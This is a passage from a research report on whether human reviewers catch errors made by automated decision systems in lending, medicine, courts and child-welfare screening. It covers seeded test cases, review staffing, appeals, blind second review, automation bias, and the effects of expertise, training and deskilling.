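Seeded errors should resemble the system's real mistakes. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of projected images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. A loan file that gives the applicant's age as 150 would look just as artificial. The best source of seeded errors is probably the firm's own record of mistakes that customers, auditors or validators have found.

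The share of seeded cases in a test also affects how often reviewers catch them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer, but readers found the same cancers when half of cases did. A test session with many errors will therefore make reviewers look better than they are in daily work.

But testing is slow when the share of test cases is realistic. The airport added images to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a hypothetical loan officer who reviews 40 files a day would see just over one seeded file a day and need about four months to reach 100. A firm can get a result for a whole team much sooner than for one person.

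Reviewers may also be more careful when they know that the firm tests them. Airports use projected test images to keep screeners alert as well as to measure them. The detection rate from such a programme may therefore not hold if the tests stop. Testing can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly conclude that a suspicious bag is safe when the system tells them it contains no projected image.

### When the cases concern patients

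A wrong output inserted into a real patient's record to test a reviewer could lead to the wrong treatment if the reviewer misses it. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only where this does not affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* warns against "cavalierly" manipulating clinical practice to change how readily radiologists report a finding.

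A hospital could test doctors on closed cases in a separate session, which is safe, but the doctors would know they were being tested. It could instead put fictional patients into the ordinary queue and block any resulting orders. That is more realistic, but doctors would spend time on the fictional cases while real patients wait. The airport's procedure is a partial model, because the system reveals a detected test image at once and the screener then examines the passenger's bag again without it. It seems fair to tell staff that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

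### Review time and staffing

Arithmetic can show that a firm has too few reviewers for the work it claims they do. Suppose a bank's software raises 40,000 money-laundering alerts a month and an analyst needs six minutes for each. The bank needs 4,000 hours of review a month, or about 27 analysts working 150 hours each. If it employs nine, they have about two minutes per alert, so they must hurry or fall behind. The 1.2 seconds per claim alleged at Cigna, which the company disputes, would be an extreme case of too little time for review.

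The six-minute figure needs a basis. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that no single amount of time is right for every decision, and suggests going through the process with reviewers several times to estimate how much time they need. The bank could time competent analysts on alerts with known answers and count only the alerts they judged correctly.

Even 27 people may be too few, because nobody concentrates for 150 hours a month. If the bank's analysts spend 100 hours a month on alerts and the rest on breaks, training and other tasks, the bank needs 40 analysts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

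Sufficient time does not prove that the review was good. A log may show a file open for six minutes while the analyst was on the phone. The bank would also get an average of six minutes if analysts spent two minutes on each of 36,000 alerts and 42 minutes on each of the other 4,000. That split might be sensible, since many alerts have an obvious innocent explanation, or it might mean that analysts clear most alerts without properly checking them.

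Faster reviews are not necessarily less accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new screen for checking the work of AI agents. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

A firm also cannot rely on what reviewers say about their own work or on how busy they look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates people's confidence in their oversight, the checks they carry out, and whether they find and fix a seeded defect, which can differ considerably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not reveal them. Similarly, a loan officer who opens every document but never compares the card's balance with its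 limit would leave a log that looks as thorough as that of an officer who does.

### Why appeals are a poor measure

Many firms also count how often they reverse decisions on appeal. Like the health insurers' figures given earlier, these counts don't come from a random sample of decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that some people may not appeal because they don't know how or fear that appealing will count against them. The ICO expects many challenges to machine-learning decisions to succeed, partly because the people who challenge them may be unlike those in the data the system learned from.

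The reversal rate can be misleading. In an invented example, two insurers each deny 1,000 requests. The first wrongly denies 200 and receives 100 appeals, 80 of them from wrongly denied patients. The second wrongly denies 50 and receives 50 appeals, 40 of them from wrongly denied patients. If every appeal is decided correctly, both insurers reverse 80% of appealed denials, although the first made four times as many mistakes.

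Appeals also reveal almost nothing about wrong approvals, because people don't appeal when they get what they asked for. A fall in appeals may mean that decisions have improved or that the appeal form has become harder to find. A firm can still use successful appeals to learn what kinds of error its reviewers miss and to design seeded cases.

### Blind second review

A firm can check cases that nobody appealed by having a second reviewer decide a random sample of them again. As in the audit of refused loans, the second reviewer should see neither the system's output nor the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel arrangement from a sequential one, in which the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first reviewer's decision.

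Unlike seeding, blind second review uses the system's real errors, including kinds nobody has thought of, and puts no false information into anyone's file. In the illustration above, reviewing 5% of the 40,000 alerts again would take 200 hours a month, or two analysts' time if each spends 100 hours a month on alerts.

Comparing two independent reviews of the same cases can show roughly how many errors both reviewers missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and the other finds 25, with 15 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first found, so if the two worked independently, the second probably found about half of all errors, which suggests a total of about 50. Together they found 40, so both missed about ten. The true number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to find, such as an overlooked fact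 in a scanned letter that neither reviewer opened.

The EDPS recommends recording how often reviewers agree, but reviewers can agree often without reading the cases. Two reviewers who each accept 95% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time. Careful reviewers may disagree because the policy is vague. Someone senior therefore has to settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements.

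In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, all ten annotators judged the same 50 errors in a pilot to measure how much they agreed. In the main study, annotators assessed the original error, and could write their own correction, before seeing one drafted by a model. Senior reviewers also checked a random 10% of certain items.

A firm can use the same sequence in daily work by having reviewers record a judgment before they see the system's output. If a loan officer records an approval, then changes it to a decline after seeing the system's wrong recommendation, the record shows automation bias in that case. An ordinary log would show only that the officer agreed with the system.

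## Do human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems?

Reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but the share varies too much between studies for a single detection rate to mean much. Researchers have measured this share by planting errors, as a firm does with seeded cases, or by studying systems that went wrong by accident. The most encouraging results come from reviewers who had information the system lacked, such as what a borrower told them in conversation.

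### Loan officers with the final say

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses uses a model to recommend whether to approve each application and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the borrower online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit if the company had used the model's terms.

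On average, the officers' decisions were more profitable. The officers added more profit when they recorded facts a model cannot easily use, such as why a borrower was involved in a lawsuit or whether relatives would help. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

Profit is only a rough guide to whether officers caught errors. Most of the difference came from loan size, and an officer can raise profit by lending more to a good customer the model had also approved. The data also leave out refused applicants, so they can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

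Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment that comes closer to measuring errors. Some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and others did not. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that those who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but chose better cases in which to disagree, typically ones where the factors seemed to contradict one another. Evaluators working with the algorithm refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, because the algorithm was usually right.

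An earlier experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta covered 428 lenders that give business customers time to pay. Chen and colleagues report that lenders with more freedom to depart from the machine's recommendation reduced their credit risk more, on average.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can count errors more directly in medical experiments because they know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

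These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these doctors lost about 28 percentage points on those three.

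Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 instances where the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer only 31 times.

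Doctors who thought that at least one source supported the assistant's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 instances, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw no support. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may simply have been harder. The 48 instances exclude those in which the doctor and the assistant were both wrong, so doctors probably caught a smaller share of all the assistant's errors than 31 in 48.

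Pathologists did much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those (10%) the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and made a worse diagnosis as a result. A fairer comparison with the dermatologists would include only cases that the pathologists would otherwise have diagnosed correctly, and the proportion would be higher among those.

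### Law students and debt cases

Reviewers can also do well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In Los Angeles, debt collectors ask the court for judgments against people who have not responded to a lawsuit, and court staff must check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an AI assistant that assesses seven of these requirements and cites the relevant passages in the files, which average about 55 pages (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

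In one study, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without an automated assistant. Students who had the assistant were about five percentage points more accurate on average across the seven requirements, and took a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few on points that unassisted students got right. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences were not statistically significant.

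### Fair and discriminatory recommendations

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to notice, because it may only become visible across many decisions. In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

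The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew, so they had 528 other people do two tasks. Adding up numbers stood in for a job, and a game in which people could repay or keep borrowed money stood in for a loan. The researchers used the results to build two kinds of AI model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither characteristic.

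Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI at the same low rate. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still influenced their choices. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because the professionals' own preferences continued to affect their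 choices.

The professionals thus had a high override rate, but their overrides did not remove the discrimination.

Unlike missing an absent card limit, following a discriminatory recommendation in this experiment was not necessarily a mistake about the applicant. The generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones, at least on the data used to build them, and the professionals' pay depended on performance. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described similar pressures at work. They said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

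### When staff overrode mistaken scores

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

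When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. Staff seem to have chosen the extra investigations well. Social workers later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Some of the highest scores required an investigation unless a manager agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 66% of all reports flagged this way and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode mistaken flags somewhat more often but still followed most of them.

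The staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even where the fault had given the model false data. A worker who heard something alarming might have investigated regardless of the score. That protects the child just as well as noticing the error, but a loan officer whose screen shows only a score has no other information to use and could not be expected to do as well.

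Other professionals also resist algorithms. In a college admissions experiment, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) found that arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions made little difference to experts' decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges frequently override algorithms and that a subset of them outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The other judges did not, so reviewers who override a system are not necessarily good at finding its errors.

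### The average result

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared what 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents require of people with the research at the time. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Seven of the documents called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it precisely. He also argued that requiring a reviewer can do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame to front-line staff.

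Green knew of the Allegheny study but weighed it against many others in which people followed wrong outputs or overrode correct ones. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. His conclusion now seems too broad, because the newer lending and court studies describe reviewers who improved on a system or caught most of its mistakes. His point about definitions is also dated, because the ICO's draft guidance now lists five criteria.

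The broadest averages come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pools 370 results from experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, based on the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. Better AI has therefore not removed the problem. These are averages over very different tasks, including creative ones, and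 in many of the experiments people had help with a task rather than reviewing a finished decision.

A person can make an accurate system worse partly because it leaves few errors to correct. Review helps only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. Suppose reviewers detect and correct 60% of errors. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, they can spoil up to about 26% of its correct outputs and still do more good than harm. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they can spoil only about 1.2%. Reviewers of more accurate systems therefore have to be more selective about which outputs they change, as Lu's loan evaluators were.

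### Conditions that change the result

Researchers have tested some of the conditions that might make reviewers better or worse. Others rest on observation or on reasoning from related tasks.

| Condition | Probable effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | Reviewers miss more of them | Experiments on medical images; inference for wrong AI outputs |
| Heavy workload, fatigue | Reviewers add less | Field data on loan officers, not an experiment |
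| Little time | Reviewers rely more on the system | One small experiment with pathology experts |
| Explanations | Help in some settings, mislead in others | Several experiments with conflicting results |
| Confidence scores | Unclear | Inference |
| Person judges first | Exposes automation bias but does not prevent it | Experiments |
| Disagreeing is costly | Fewer overrides | Field data and interviews |

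**Rarity.** Readers in the mammogram experiment described earlier missed more cancers when cancers were rare, but that experiment concerned rare disease, not rare errors in recommendations. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives an economic reason to expect something similar with AI. In its model, people gain less from paying attention as the system improves, so a better system can lead to worse results from the person and system together. The lung pathology trial is a counterexample, because the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of observations, yet its errors seldom did harm.

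**Workload and time.** Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one about 7% of the time. Under time pressure they did this no more often, but they relied more on the AI and their errors were larger. Chen and colleagues found that the Chinese loan officers' review added less during the busiest hours and around national holidays. Busy hours and holidays are indirect signs of fatigue, and the applications that arrive then may also differ from those at other times.

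A heavy workload may cause reviewers to miss errors even without AI. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case. The court had granted all 92 requests for judgment that Worledge and colleagues examined, although six had defects that should have stopped the judgment. Law students working without the assistant rejected 73% of cases with such defects. The students had up to ten minutes and a checklist, and knew they were in a study, so time alone may not explain the difference.

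Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not correct the problem. Lu's experiment and a related one with a microloan company suggest that explanations can help. In the microloan experiment, Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators decided better when they had both explanations and extensive information about the borrower.

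These results may differ because only some explanations give the reviewer something to check. A loan officer who reads "high card use lowered the score" can look at the credit report and see that the credit limit is missing. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's weak finances wouldn't direct the officer to the report. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. But the dermatologists had sources to check and were still misled, so a source helps only if the reviewer can tell whether it supports the answer.

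**Confidence scores.** None of the studies described here isolates the effect of showing reviewers the system's confidence score. The score should help if it is lower when the system is wrong, because reviewers can then spend their time on the doubtful cases. It could do harm if it is high when the system is wrong, as might happen when a scoring model misreads a card's limit.

In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Reviewers who record their own judgment first can still abandon a correct answer. The dermatologists had all committed to an answer before they saw the assistant's.

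**Reviewers can face pressure not to disagree with an automated system.** When Allegheny County introduced its tool, staff needed a manager's approval to dismiss reports with high scores. Before the tool, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have fallen under this rule. Afterwards they investigated 71%. The rule may have caused some of this increase, and so may the high scores themselves. The loan officers who lagged behind their colleagues in approvals faced a different pressure, since each refusal left them further behind.

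In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Personal ties and approval targets then did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions. This gives some support to the earlier advice that reviewers should have to give reasons even when they agree with the system, though none of these studies tested it.

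### From a short experiment to a full working day

A typical experiment lasts a few hours, and participants see far more errors than they would at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and radiologists who saw that many errors in practice would probably soon stop trusting the product.

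Few researchers have studied how people's behaviour changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with the effects of repeated use. They describe three ways people may change. At the bank, for example, a loan officer who has found no errors for months may stop opening credit reports. If the software flags missing data in half of all files and the gaps rarely matter, the officer may start to ignore the flags. Or the officer may learn that the model mishandles missing card limits and start checking for them.

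The first two changes would make an experiment's results look too favourable and the third would make them look too pessimistic, so published results can't simply be reduced by a standard amount. Wang and Baiocchi propose that staff start and stop using a tool at different times. A bank that introduced its model branch by branch could give the same seeded cases to officers with a year's experience of it and to officers new to it. If the branches were otherwise similar, the difference between the two groups' results would show the effect of habit.

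Field studies avoid some of these problems. The Allegheny data cover about 16 months of real decisions with the tool, and the Chinese data cover a full year. Reviewers did fairly well in both, so we should not assume that the worst laboratory results describe daily work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* adds a smaller piece of evidence from real consultations. Researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from other doctors' notes, so the doctors with the chatbot were probably not copying its assessments. The trial did not show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

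But the staff in Allegheny County had listened to the call, and the Chinese loan officers spent half an hour with each borrower. Their results provide little evidence about an officer who confirms forty refusals in ten minutes, or a medical director who sees only two mismatched codes.

None of these studies covers money-laundering alerts or insurance claims, so any conclusion about either is an inference. Alerts may be particularly hard to review because many have an innocent explanation, and analysts get used to overruling the software. The serious mistake is then to dismiss the rare alert that is correct. The closest evidence on that mistake comes from studies of mammogram readers and airport screeners rather than from experiments on automation bias.

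## Do expertise and training make reviewers better at it?

Experienced reviewers follow a system's wrong advice less often than novices, but they still follow a good deal of it. There is less evidence on training. Reviewers who take general courses on AI still often follow wrong advice, and few researchers have tested the more promising idea of practising on a system's known mistakes. Part of the difficulty is that "competence" covers three things, and most rules on human review require only one or two.

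### Three kinds of competence

The loan officer who noticed the missing card limit knew the subject, in this case how to read a credit report. The officer also knew the system and its limitations, including how the model treats a missing card limit. Spotting the blank field and doubting the score on an ordinary working day, in a file that otherwise looked normal, also took skill at noticing errors. Someone could pass written exams on both lending and the model without having that skill.

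Authority and time are separate from competence because the employer provides them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists authority separately from competence and takes it to mean that reviewers can override the system without harming their careers. A bank that confuses authority or time with competence will choose the wrong remedy. If officers find missing limits in a test session with plenty of time but overlook them in the daily queue, they probably need fewer files rather than another course.

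### What the rules ask for

The table leaves out authority and time, and covers only what each text asks about the reviewer's own competence.

| Rule or standard | Subject | System and its limits | Noticing errors | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Unspecified "competence" | Unspecified | No | None specified |
| ICO draft guidance | Reviewer should be "qualified" | Yes | Only knowing where errors may arise | None specified |
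| California privacy regulations | No | Yes, how to interpret and use the output | No | None specified |
| EU AI Act | Unspecified "necessary competence" | Yes | Awareness of automation bias | None specified |
| SR 26-2, for model validators | Yes | Yes | Critical analysis of the model | None specified |
| FINRA, rules on supervision | Yes | No | No | Exam for principals |
| EBA lending guidelines | Yes | Expected of the bank as a whole | No | Training records would do |
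| FDA exemption for decision support | Yes | The developer explains it | No | Licence or similar credential |
| Joint Commission guidance | No | Yes | No | Documented training |
| Medicare Advantage and California's SB 1120 | Yes | No | No | Licence |
| Draft Annex 22 | Training for the task | Unclear | Yes, through consistent performance | Training and monitored performance |
| PCAOB, AS 2201 | Yes | Depends on the review | Indirectly | Auditor's judgment, sometimes re-performance |

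The strictest proof of competence required is a licence or an exam in the subject, and nobody has to pass an exam on the system they review. Only draft Annex 22 and the audit standard cover how well people perform. The other texts are in effect based on the assumption that someone who knows the subject, or has had some training on the system, will notice when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly on doctors.

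### Does experience help?

In the 2023 experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference: inexperienced readers got 79.7% right, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

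When the system's advice was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as novices, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Moderately experienced readers did barely better than novices, so a rule that requires "experience" without specifying how much may achieve little. A manager who compared the readers only on cases where the system was right would have concluded that they were equally good.

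A smaller study found a stronger effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans with false AI findings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 when they saw those findings. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

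MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts judging skin moles became more accurate because they relied on the AI more, and that wrong advice hurt them more than right advice helped. The clinicians in the study had a harder task, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

Reviewers can also recognise the right answer and still follow the system's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes trainee radiologists who received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Similarly, a bank officer could write down that a card limit is missing and then confirm the refusal anyway.

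Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied which radiologists benefit from having AI at all. They had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without a real AI system's predictions. Some radiologists improved with the predictions and others got worse. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who improved.

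The radiologists' accuracy without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another, weaker readers did not gain significantly more. A simpler analysis misleadingly suggested that the weakest gained most, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge a case unaided will probably do better on the same case next time, whatever help is available. The AI's accuracy did matter. Its errors made the radiologists less accurate, even though they had seen sample predictions beforehand.

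These results can be reconciled. Dratsch and colleagues looked specifically at wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues averaged over cases in which the AI was mostly helpful. One possible explanation is that experienced readers lose less from bad advice but also gain less from good advice, so their net change is the same as a novice's. If so, a firm should prefer experienced people for catching errors, but experience would be little help in deciding who should get an AI assistant.

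*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with AI advice. It reanalysed five studies in which the same people judged the same cases with and without AI. The tasks included detecting skin cancer and faked videos.

### Does training help?

The best-known trial of trained reviewers is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues described earlier. Errors in ChatGPT's suggestions lowered the scores of AI-trained doctors by about 14 percentage points, so the course on AI was not enough to prevent the harm. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped.

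Qazi and colleagues tested an addition to such training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion, based on the average rating from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9).

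The traffic light is an on-screen aid rather than training, and it works only while it is displayed. Its effect suggests that the doctors could reason well enough once something directed them to the doubtful suggestions. But if the three other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will presumably be green, and the doctor will have even more reason to accept the error.

Experience of a system's mistakes does not automatically teach people to expect them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had classed as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were in fact equally sensitive. The doctors could have worked this out from the results of each treatment, but they struggled to. Loan officers get much worse feedback on the applications they refuse than these doctors got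 on their treatments.

Training can even do harm if it uses only examples where the system is correct. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were always correct, which was meant to establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* A vendor's demonstration may well establish a system's credibility with a bank's new staff in the same way.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the opposite approach, in which reviewers practise on cases that the system is known to get wrong. A 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey supports this. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following bad advice. The experiment was small, and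 its setting was very different from banking or medicine. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and then an exercise with a chatbot, and notes that there has been little evaluation of such training.

A bank could test fairly cheaply whether training helps its own officers. It could have half of them spend an afternoon reviewing a mix of old files, some that the model scored correctly and some in which it mishandled missing data, and explain each mistake afterwards. A month later, it could plant errors in both groups' files and compare how many each group finds. One reason to include the explanations is that the doctors failed to learn from results alone.

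### Can people lose the skill?

A reviewer who rarely works without the system may get worse at the underlying task, and then at judging the system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) made this worry famous. It covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

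Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill.

The study's weakness is its before-and-after design. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that statistical adjustment removed all the differences between the two groups of patients. Zhou also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what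 they find.

In the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues think the fall in unaided performance suggests that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would have fallen both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

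In reply to letters about the study, the researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the matter. Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after its removal their rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no decline in performance in unaided examinations over three years at one centre in Japan.

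Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the loss is temporary, the Polish study is closer to a reviewer's usual situation, because a loan officer doesn't stop using the model before checking its work. An officer who is used to a warning for missing data may stop looking for blank fields and miss one that the software fails to flag.

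van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters, object to the word "deskilling". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, which is harmless as long as somebody can still do it when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Both would be easy to copy in a bank, where officers could decide a few applications a week before seeing the score.

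### When the system is more accurate than its reviewer

Suppose a system is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions, its reviewer, working alone, is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree in about 185. The system will be right in about 142 of those and the reviewer in about 43. A reviewer who overrides the system at every disagreement therefore lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, so the reviewer must be able to identify cases where the system is more likely to be wrong than right.

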